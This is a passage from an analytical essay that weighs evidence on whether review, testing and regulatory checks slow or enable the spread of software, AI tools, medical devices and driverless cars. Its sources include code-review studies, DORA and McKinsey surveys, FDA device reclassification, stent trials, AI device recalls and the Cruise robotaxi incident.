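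By these figures, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer therefore examined about as many changes closely as before. The rest of the additional pull requests were approved without comment, reviewed automatically or not reviewed.

There is direct evidence that human review delayed changes. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so extra repairs probably don't explain the delay. Among changes with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging before the rise, about 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026. The delay across all changes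 fell back in 2026 because more of them bypassed this kind of review. These results fit the simple queue model, although AI-written changes may also be more complicated in ways their size doesn't show.

There is little sign in the company's records that cutting back on human review did harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers didn't do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after merging AI-written code. This is some of the best evidence for the speed objection, because it suggests that much of the earlier review had delayed work without preventing many serious faults. But the automated reviewers may have caught the faults instead, in which case the company replaced one check with a faster one. He et al. also had no data on incidents, unfixed defects, or how hard the code would be to maintain.

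Data from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, are less reassuring. The company tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output, according to *Vibe Coding*. Faros has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and teams that adopted AI heavily may have changed in other ways.

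*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI in open-source projects had received no review or comment from anyone but their author. The figure was about 87% for contributors who owned none of the project's code, though one would expect their changes to be checked most closely, and about 61% for the half with the most ownership. Changes took an average of 0.18 days to merge for the first group and 1.03 days for the second. The time people spend reviewing AI-written changes is therefore unlikely to be what limits these projects' output.

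### More code, but few extra releases

A merged change may never reach a user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from first lines to published releases. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while the agents in the last column edit files and run tests under the developer's supervision. A commit is a saved set of changes.

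| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of successive tools and estimate that commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, which work without supervision. The paper gives no release effect for these agents because they can't publish releases. Without them, the estimated rise in commits is still about 140%.

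Their explanation is that each stage needs both the output of the stage before and additional human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. Programmers have to turn code into a coherent change, for example, and someone has to decide what goes into a release. In the model they fitted to the autocomplete results, if output at one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

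(0.75·A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the first stage's output raises the second's by 43%, and even unlimited output from the first stage would raise the second's by only 59%. Five steps separate lines of code from releases, so unlimited code would produce only about 9% more releases if people's work at the later stages stayed the same. Supervised agents increase releases by more than this, probably because they also help with some of the later stages.

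Demirer and colleagues assume in their model that human effort limits each stage. That effort includes design, coordination and deciding what to publish as well as review, so the model doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. They also didn't measure how long changes waited for a reviewer.

Other explanations have little to do with human effort. A developer who publishes a new version on the first of every month will make 12 releases a year however much code goes into each. Some projects may need more than 30 weeks to turn extra code into a release, and the estimated effect on releases does grow gradually. The release figures also leave out most developers, because the method requires a developer to have published something in the weeks before adoption. Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who started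 using Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is too small to explain the effect of agents on commits, but it shows that the estimates depend on who adopts a tool and when.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, even though Apple reviews apps before listing them. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good or users had no time to find them, and faster review would not have helped with either problem.

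A company could learn more by randomly letting some low-risk changes skip human review, then comparing how soon each group reached users and how often each caused problems. Until someone does this, we can tell from the records that review delays many individual changes, but not how much additional useful software would exist without it.

### Amazon's case for proof

The most detailed support for the claim that checking makes teams faster comes from accounts by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS uses formal methods, which include mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification and software that searches a design for errors. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, say these methods let cautious engineers make bolder changes without taking more risk.

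One of their examples is Aurora, a database that spreads its data over several machines. Completing a transaction originally took two network round trips between these machines. When engineers wrote a formal model of the process, they saw that 1.5 round trips would be just as safe. In another case, a team made an encryption program handle up to 94% more work on one of Amazon's processors, then proved that the faster program was correct.

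The two cases bear differently on the objection that validation replaces intelligence. The engineers came up with the improvement to the encryption program themselves, and the proof confirmed it. In the Aurora case, writing a specification helped them find the improvement, so the checking process contributed to the idea as well as to its safety.

The most ambitious example is AWS's authorization engine, which decides more than a billion times a second whether to allow a customer's request for data or services. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that changes to the old engine already had to pass automated tests, several rounds of code review, a central security team and outside attempts to break in. Even so, engineers found it increasingly hard to be confident that a complex change was safe to deploy. They were holding back improvements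 because they didn't trust their checks to catch every fault, so a more reliable check could plausibly speed them up.

They spent four years building a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The new engine went into use in 2024 without incident and made decisions three times as fast as the old one. Chakarov and colleagues say they have since been able to change it quickly and confidently.

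Even with the proof, the engineers needed ordinary testing to find out whether the specification matched what the old engine did. Throughout 2023, they ran both engines on real requests, without letting the new one make any decisions. This exposed subtle behaviour that was missing from the specification. They needed eight versions before the two engines agreed on a final set of 10¹⁵ requests.

This checking took a lot of work. The new engine has about 2,750 lines of program code in Dafny and more than 11,500 lines of specifications and proofs. Brooker and Desai add that formal methods are hard to learn and that few universities teach even the basics. Spending four years may be worthwhile for a program that runs a billion times a second, but most software would be obsolete before the proof was finished.

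AWS is also reporting on its own work, and it has no comparison group. *An unexpected discovery*, a post on the company's security blog, claims that verified code often runs faster than the unverified code it replaces, partly because fixing bugs during verification also speeds up the code. But replacement code has other advantages, because its programmers know where the old program was slow. The authorization team also found further improvements by measuring the new engine on real traffic. A second team that spent four years rewriting the engine with ordinary tests might have made it just as fast, though it might also have been too nervous to deploy the result. AWS has an obvious reason to publicise its successes, and a team that gave up on a proof after two years would be much less likely to write about it.

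## Surveys of developers and firms

Amazon's accounts cover one company, whereas surveys can cover thousands of teams. The best-known survey of software teams comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google. The 2025 survey received nearly 5,000 responses, according to *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025). The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) reports that nine in ten respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

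### Are fast teams also stable?

DORA surveys people about the software they work on. It measures throughput by how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers when a release fails. It measures stability by the share of releases that cause a failure and, more recently, the share that are unplanned and made only to fix a problem. RedMonk notes that unplanned releases are usually more common than failures, so they provide a second measure of instability.

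DORA's founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, argued in *Accelerate* (2018) that teams don't have to give up stability to be fast, because the fastest teams also tended to be the most stable. Their explanation is that good teams release small changes and test them automatically, which makes releases quicker and safer.

Some of this is arithmetic. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a month, each with a 2% chance of containing a fault. If the team releases all 20 together, about a third of its releases will fail. If it releases them one at a time, only 2% will fail. The team looks far more stable, but its users still get the same average of 0.4 faults a month. The real benefit of separate releases is that when one fails, a programmer has to search one change for the fault instead of 20.

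Until 2025, DORA sorted teams into tiers from low to elite. It now describes seven types of team using eight measures, including throughput, stability, burnout and friction. These types can account for teams that work fast but unreliably, and for exhausted teams whose work is still reliable.

### Approval by an outside board

*Accelerate* reports the DORA finding most relevant to the speed objection. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, yet just as many of their changes failed. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work did better, but so did teams with no approval process, which weakens DORA as evidence for checking.

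The result is plausible because a board that meets once a week adds days of waiting, and its members usually know less about the code than the programmer's teammates do. In the break-even condition, such a board has a large t and a small d. Forsgren and colleagues recommend peer review combined with automated tests, which do most of the checking before anyone asks for approval.

But the survey doesn't show that a company could abolish its board without harm. Suppose 20% of changes to fragile old systems fail without a board and 10% fail with one, while 10% of changes to modern systems fail without any board. If only the owners of fragile systems set up boards, both groups in the survey will have a 10% failure rate, and the boards will look useless even though they halve the failure rate of fragile systems.

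### AI, speed and stability

DORA's 2024 survey found that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability, according to DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*. Respondents nevertheless thought their code had improved slightly. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised, because there is always pressure to go faster and stability comes second. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools, so it had little reason to invent the bad stability results.

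Larger changes may be the cause. DX Coach quotes Laura Tacho's view that the risk comes less from bad code than from AI users putting more code into each change. In the earlier example, when a team uses AI to make 40 changes a month and releases them together, 55% of its releases fail instead of 33%, even if each change is as good as before.

These results also qualify the claim that fast teams are stable. Teams that speed up through small changes and automated tests may well become more stable too, but there is no reason to expect the same of teams that speed up by generating more code.

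DORA followed its annual survey with a 2026 report on the return on investment from AI. The blogger 7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, takes three alarming figures from it: incidents per pull request rose by 242%, monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, and the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in the report's model. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet the post describes teams completing more work. These two figures probably come from different groups of teams or count incidents differently. The third figure is much milder, at one extra failure per 100 changes.

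In DORA's 2024 survey, 39% of respondents reported little or no trust in AI-generated code. Distrust gives developers a reason to check the code, but the figure doesn't show how long they spend checking or whether that time is well spent. METR's first trial showed that developers are also poor judges of their own speed. Their answers about how often they release are probably more reliable than their answers about how effective they feel.

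### What limits the use of AI in firms?

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any effect on earnings before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025.

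Checking could be one reason why earnings have not followed adoption, but the survey doesn't show whether it is. It covered running costs, which one in five respondents said had limited their organisation's use of AI, and the risks organisations were working to reduce. It did not cover whether a check had delayed a project or made one possible. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, thinks the main limit is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change, which is something McKinsey sells advice on.

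Firms have reasons to check AI output. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 51% of respondents reported at least one bad consequence of using AI, and 30% reported inaccurate output, according to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*. But a firm that has seen errors may check more, use AI less, or accept the errors.

The best support for the claim that checking enables scaling comes from the 6% of respondents whom McKinsey calls high performers. They attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and say it has brought significant value. They are more likely than others to have decided when a person must validate a model's output, and they work on reducing more risks. They are also more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most parts of the business.

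The same people are about three times as likely to say that costs have limited their use of coding agents. Running short of money is not a plausible cause of success with AI. Firms that use a lot of AI run up large bills and have more output to check, so cost limits and checking could both result from heavy use rather than cause success. The survey also had only 92 high performers. In a simple random sample of that size, a figure of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

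### What firms say about rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor, disputes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts that badly designed rules can do harm, and cites research on small American banks after the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. In that research, 90% of banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages or lines of credit. One of his sources is a working paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation.

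A withdrawn mortgage is closer to the strong speed objection than a complaint about paperwork is, because people can no longer get the product. It would help to know which mortgages the banks withdrew, since Dodd-Frank was partly meant to stop reckless lending. The law also imposed many duties unrelated to testing a product before release.

Any fixed cost is a larger burden for small firms. A $50,000 assessment would be 5% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million, but 0.005% for one that earns $1 billion. Small European developers face this problem with the EU's AI Act, which requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they go on the market. But a small firm may also gain more from the assessment than a famous competitor would, if a hospital becomes willing to buy from an unknown company because of it, and a survey limited to costs will not measure that gain.

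Before a rule takes effect, firms can only predict its effects on them, and such predictions can be badly wrong. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Firms that dislike a proposed rule also have a reason to overstate its costs, because legislators may read the survey.

Abiri also reports that the Chinese technology company Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment. He mentions this to show that China regulates AI too, but it is also one of the clearest examples in his article of a check slowing the release of an AI product.

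### Does good governance speed companies up?

Abiri's main reply to the speed objection is that companies report faster development under well-designed governance. His sources support this claim much less than he suggests.

The most concrete figures come from IBM. *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency* (Montgomery, 2024) describes the company's test of a standard way to record where data came from and how people may use it. Over eight months, the average time to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for data from outside IBM and by 62% for its own. These times fell even though requests were rising sharply, which usually makes queues longer.

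However, IBM changed other technology and procedures in the same eight months, so the standard may account for only part of the time saved. Montgomery is IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and the company sells AI governance services. More importantly, she compares a slow check with a faster one. If clearing a dataset used to take ten days, a 58% cut would reduce that to just over four, and a company with no clearance process would still start four days earlier. IBM's figures support designing checks well, but they don't show that having a check is faster than having none.

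An earlier version of Abiri's article also argued that structure can streamline development, relying on experience with a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The page it cites, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), is a general guide to the framework and its drafts, not a study of how fast companies work. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes NIST's pilot of a different programme and explains how the evaluation worked. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot.

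Another of Abiri's examples is the financial sandbox, in which a regulator lets firms try new products on a limited scale under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs one as part of a wider support programme. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness* reports that the time needed to decide on an application for authorisation fell by about 40%. Raconteur reported this as a 40% increase in firms' "speed to market", which is a much larger claim. For example, a firm that spends two years building a product and is then authorised in three months instead of five would reach the market only about 7% sooner.

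FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* cites an independent study which found that sandbox firms were 50% more likely than their peers to raise funding. But the FCA supported 686 firms out of 1,563 applications, or 44%, so it may have picked firms that would have done well anyway. Eight in ten firms that used the FCA's innovation services called them useful. Yet FF News reports that most sandbox firms found the authorisation process daunting, and that start-ups without experience of financial regulation struggled most. Firms may value help with the process and still want it to be simpler.

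Abiri's evidence about what companies want is weaker still. One version of the article claims that 87% of IT decision-makers prefer clear regulation to none. Its source, AMPLYFI's *How institutional investment trends are reshaping market intelligence in 2025*, discusses a survey by the crypto exchange Coinbase and the consultancy EY-Parthenon, which asked institutional investors about cryptocurrencies and other digital assets. Investors' support for clear crypto rules is weak evidence that software firms want compulsory tests for AI.

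He also notes that European AI investment grew by 80% in 2024 despite the AI Act. But the Act's first duties did not apply until February 2025, so the growth suggests only that the prospect of regulation did not scare investors away. It does not show what effect the checks themselves will have.

### How a survey could test whether checking enables scaling

The hardest problem for all these surveys is that able teams may both test more and release more often. Suppose 100 able teams release ten times a month and 100 struggling teams release twice a month, whether or not they test heavily. If 80 of the able teams and 20 of the struggling ones test heavily, the heavy testers will average 8.4 releases a month and the others 3.6. In a survey, heavy testing would appear to more than double the release rate, even though it makes no difference to any team.

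Following the same firms over time would help separate the effect of checks from a firm's general competence, which changes slowly. McKinsey has 552 respondents who answered in both 2025 and 2026. It could ask which of their firms introduced a new check for AI agents between the two surveys, and whether those firms then expanded their use of agents more than the others did. A firm might still introduce checks because it had already decided to expand, so the survey should also ask when and why each firm made these changes.

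Surveys would also be more useful if they asked about specific cases rather than whether governance is valuable. A survey could ask managers who had limited the use of their firm's most recent AI agent, what that person had wanted to see first, and what happened once the check was in place. The refund shop's finance director would say that she raised her cap once someone was checking the agent's work. If hundreds of randomly chosen managers told similar stories, that would be good evidence that checking often removes an obstacle to wider use. The survey should also ask about agents that firms abandoned while waiting for approval, because leaving them out would make the successes look more typical than they are.

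Even then, the director can only guess what she would have done without the check. She might have raised the cap anyway after six months without problems, or under pressure from a competitor. She also can't answer on behalf of customers who left because the agent treated them badly.

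## Medical devices and driverless cars: systems that must pass a safety gate

Surveys can't show what firms would have done under different rules. The record on medical devices is closer to an experiment, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved some kinds of device to lighter checks while leaving similar kinds alone, and Europe and the United States have tested the same products to different standards. The record on driverless cars is much shorter and covers only a handful of companies.

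### Three classes of device

The FDA sorts devices by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, generally only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, usually have to show through a process called 510(k) that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Class III devices sustain life or could do serious harm, and their makers generally need evidence from clinical trials.

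*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms, in which the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a Class III device. At those averages, a product that would earn $60 million before these costs is worth developing in Class II but not in Class III. A stricter class can therefore prevent a product from being developed at all, as the strong speed objection claims. However, the firms reported their own costs and had some reason to overstate them.

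### Going first

The first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waits longer than its followers. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 34% longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 21 months for followers and 28 for pioneers. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, she estimated that the delay costs $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market.

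The delay also shortens the pioneer's head start. If a competitor applies a year later, the pioneer has the market to itself for a year when both wait equally long, but for less than five months when the pioneer waits 7.2 months longer. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they find a long wait harder to finance. Earlier research on drugs, by contrast, had found an advantage for whoever came first.

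Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, and that they fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines. Much of the pioneer's extra wait therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what the regulator requires, rather than from the difficulty of judging new technology. The FDA could reduce that uncertainty without dropping any tests, and according to the Smith School of Business, Stern recommends timely guidance and better communication.

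Guidelines wouldn't remove the trials themselves. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, looked at 27 devices that the FDA had prioritized because they addressed an unmet medical need. The median length of the main trial was three years, and the longest took about seven.

Long checks can also discourage invention because a patent's term starts when the company files for it, so each month of assessment after that is a month less of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the European rules, describes a 2026 model in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise companies' development effort for Europe by about 13%. The extension would make up for some of the delay without weakening the test, although buyers would presumably pay high prices for longer.

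### When the FDA lightened its checks

Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a less strictly regulated class. He compared them with three groups: types with similar records beforehand, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved only later. The groups had followed similar trends before the changes, which makes it more likely that the changes caused the later differences. The table gives his main estimates.

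| Outcome | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | At least 140% more | About 62% more, but uncertain |
| New firms filing patents | 164% to 284% more | 72% more |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | 32% lower |
| Hospitalisations linked to the device | Possible rise, not statistically clear | 61% to 71% fewer |

After a move from Class III to Class II, new patents also received two to three times as many citations, so companies were not just filing trivial ones. Rogers gives soft contact lenses as one example, which the FDA took nearly a decade to move to Class II, in 1994. A later lens patent was worth an estimated $930 million.

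Some of the percentage increases look large because the starting numbers were small. In the FDA's records, the number of new firms entering a device type rose by 600%, from one per decade to about seven.

Patents rose gradually, as expected if companies had started new research, but applications to sell devices jumped at once, too soon for much new research to have led to products. Rogers suggests that companies already had some of these products and had held them back because approval was too expensive, or were selling them only in Europe. These are the missing products that no register of approved devices can list, and their sudden appearance is the most direct evidence so far for the strong speed objection. Applications rose by about 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA approval and by about 50% among the most experienced.

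However, these devices still had to pass the 510(k) check, so Rogers is comparing a stricter check with a lighter one. The move from Class II to Class I comes closer to removing the check, and it increased invention much less. This may be partly because these were simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, with less left to invent.

The fall in prices is also less certain than it appears in the table. Rogers used a language model to match devices to medical procedures. When he instead used matches made by professional medical coders, the estimated fall was only about 13%.

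The safety results for the move to Class I are surprising, since less checking should lead to more accidents. Rogers attributes them mainly to lawsuits. Companies that had met the FDA's requirements could use this as a defence when patients sued, and they lost that defence when the requirements were removed. Large companies, which can't easily escape a damages award through bankruptcy, improved safety the most. In 2015 the FDA moved another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence, and their safety did not change. If he is right, the threat of lawsuits replaced the safety gate and had the most effect on companies with assets to lose.

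The results for the move from Class III to Class II are less reassuring. There were only 12 such device types, and the best comparison points to a rise in hospitalisations that may be real or due to chance. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Matthew Fiedler described the results on harm in an earlier version of the paper as mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA had also picked these devices because it thought lighter rules would be enough, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen to a randomly chosen Class III device.

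Devices that had been in use for longer tended to become safer after a move, while newer ones tended to become more dangerous. Rogers puts the turning point at about 30 years for moves to Class II and 63 years for moves to Class I. He fitted straight lines to the results for individual device types to get these ages, so I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, but the pattern makes sense. After decades of use, engineers know how a product fails and have less to learn from a trial.

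### How much testing is best for stents?

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed artery in the heart. It is a Class III device in both Europe and the United States. From 2004 to 2013, Europe required companies to show that a stent was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required them to show that it was effective, which usually meant running a large randomised trial.

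Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used monthly records from 416 European and 372 American hospitals to measure what Europe and the United States each gained. European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it ten months earlier on average. But companies had published a trial before launch for 20% of the stents sold in Europe, compared with 86% in the United States. A typical American stent had been tried on 1,313 patients, compared with 280 for a typical European stent.

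Grennan and Town tested whether the extra trials taught doctors anything by looking only at Europe, where some of the stents on sale were still going through American trials and others were not. As the trials went on, European hospitals' use of the stents in trials increased and became steadier. Use of the other stents showed neither change. Doctors in Europe apparently learned from the American trials and learned almost nothing from using the stents.

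They then modeled how doctors choose stents when they are unsure how good each one is. The table shows the share of patients who would receive a stent after an examination of their heart arteries if companies had tested the same stents, sold at the same prices, for different lengths of time.

| Testing before sale | Patients who receive a stent |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| European requirements | 24.0% |
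| European requirements plus 12 months of US trials | 27.9% |
| European requirements plus 30 months of US trials | 30.3% |

This is some of the best evidence that checking enables adoption. The airline comparison and the surveys left out customers who might have refused an untested product. The model here estimates their number, predicting that about half of the patients who now get a stent would not get one without any testing. But nobody observed a market without tests, and Grennan and Town offer the first row mainly as an illustration.

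More testing also delays new stents and keeps some off the market. Grennan and Town weigh these losses against the better choices that testing allows, and estimate that the best trials would last 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. American practice was close to this. Moving from Europe's standard to the best one would have raised the total benefit to patients and companies by 4% to 6%. Europe had less reason to change than these figures suggest, because it was already learning from American trials for free. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, the benefit in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%.

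The best length of testing depends heavily on the product. If stents had varied only half as much in quality, almost no testing beyond the European level would have been worthwhile. The best length is also shorter when trials cost more. Grennan and Town assumed a cost of $1.6 million a month. At five times that cost, extra testing was no longer worthwhile when they counted the companies' costs and the products those costs would keep off the market.

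Better records could replace much of the testing. Hospitals had no system for linking each stent to the patient's later health, which is probably why doctors learned so little from use. If they could learn as much from use as from trials, at no extra cost, Europe would not need longer trials before sale, and the benefit would rise by 15% to 18%. Gans's argument for learning through use therefore depends on someone collecting the results.

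Grennan and Town count the stents that strict rules would keep off the market, but they leave out an important loss, the stents that companies would never have begun to develop. Rogers measures this kind of loss, though for other devices. Grennan and Town also can't estimate the value of basic safety checks, because both markets they studied required them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The stents were new and varied a lot in quality, so testing them could reveal a lot. Rogers studied established types of device that the regulator already considered fairly safe. Both results fit the rule from the break-even condition that a check is worth less when there are fewer faults to find.

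### Recalls of AI devices

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, according to TechTarget. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, which does not require companies to test a device on patients first. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 of these devices against the FDA's list of recalls.

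Companies had recalled 60 of the 950 devices, in 182 separate recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

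If 3% of validated devices were recalled, odds 2.8 times as high would mean a recall rate of about 8% for unvalidated devices. If validation caused the whole difference, companies would have to validate about 20 more devices to prevent one recall. That is easily worthwhile if the fault is missed tumours and validation means running the device on old scans, but much less so if the fault is a slow display and validation means a three-year trial.

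It is far from certain that validation causes the difference. Companies that validate their devices may also write better software. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch early, but the companies may also sell to more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. A company may also have tested a device without mentioning it in the public summary. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

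A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 AI devices, of which companies had recalled 43. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small one in the other direction. Both studies included too few recalls to settle the question.

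Validation before release doesn't guarantee good results afterwards, either. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review that found that even AI programs with strong clinical data often do worse in ordinary hospitals. Patients and scanners there may differ from those in the trial, the same problem as with the car that has a different camera setup.

### Approving updates in advance

A stent stays the same once implanted, but a company may want to retrain its AI software every few months. If each important change needs its own 510(k) clearance, and clearance delays a product by ten months, as the firms in Rogers's survey reported, an improved version could be out of date before anyone is allowed to use it.

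In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan lists the expected changes, describes how each will be tested and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Any other change goes through the usual process. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software at the end of 2024.

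For example, the plan for a program that looks for tumours on lung scans might let the company retrain it on scans from new hospitals, provided that each new version finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could then release four better versions in a year, but it could not use the plan to start diagnosing heart disease.

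The plan replaces a series of outside reviews with one review of the company's own test. This should make updates faster, and it gives companies an incentive to define a good update in advance. But the safety of later updates then depends on that test, which may miss faults in newer versions because, as the experiments with AI checkers showed, a better model can make errors that are harder to catch. A company that reuses the same scans for every version may also end up with a program that improves only on those scans. To find out whether the plans work, researchers could compare how often companies with and without them update similar devices and have to recall the new versions.

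### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

For a driverless car, the obvious test is to drive it and count the crashes. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far it would have to go. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car is exactly as dangerous as that, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is

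e^(−0.0000000109·m)

Cars as deadly as the average driver would have about a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without killing anyone. So a company whose cars had driven that far without a death could be 95% confident that they were no more deadly than the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. If the company changed its software during that time, it would also have to show that the earlier miles still counted as evidence for the new version. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving alone and need other methods, such as simulation, along with rules that adapt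 as evidence comes in.

Less serious harm is much easier to measure because it happens more often. At a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, a company needs only about 4 million miles without an injury to reach the same confidence.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran hundreds of scenarios that varied how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all scenarios over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

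Suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and driverless cars that are 10% safer could take over a tenth of the driving. Each year of waiting to deploy them means about 400 more deaths. If the cars also improve faster by driving on real roads, waiting delays the better cars as well.

But a regulator who wants to release cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers has to know when the cars are that safe. Measuring a death rate to within 10% takes more than 30 billion miles of driving, which no company could complete before release. The regulator has to rely on injuries, simulations and judgement, and might approve a car that is 10% worse than human drivers. Early release could also backfire if one terrible crash turned the public against the technology. Releasing a few cars in one city and adding more as the evidence improves limits both dangers, in the same way as the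 adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

### Waymo, Cruise and Tesla

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal agency has to approve a driving system before people use it. But California requires companies to get separate permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to offer them to the public.

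Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, both passed this gate. In August 2023 California allowed both to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. That October, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

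California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

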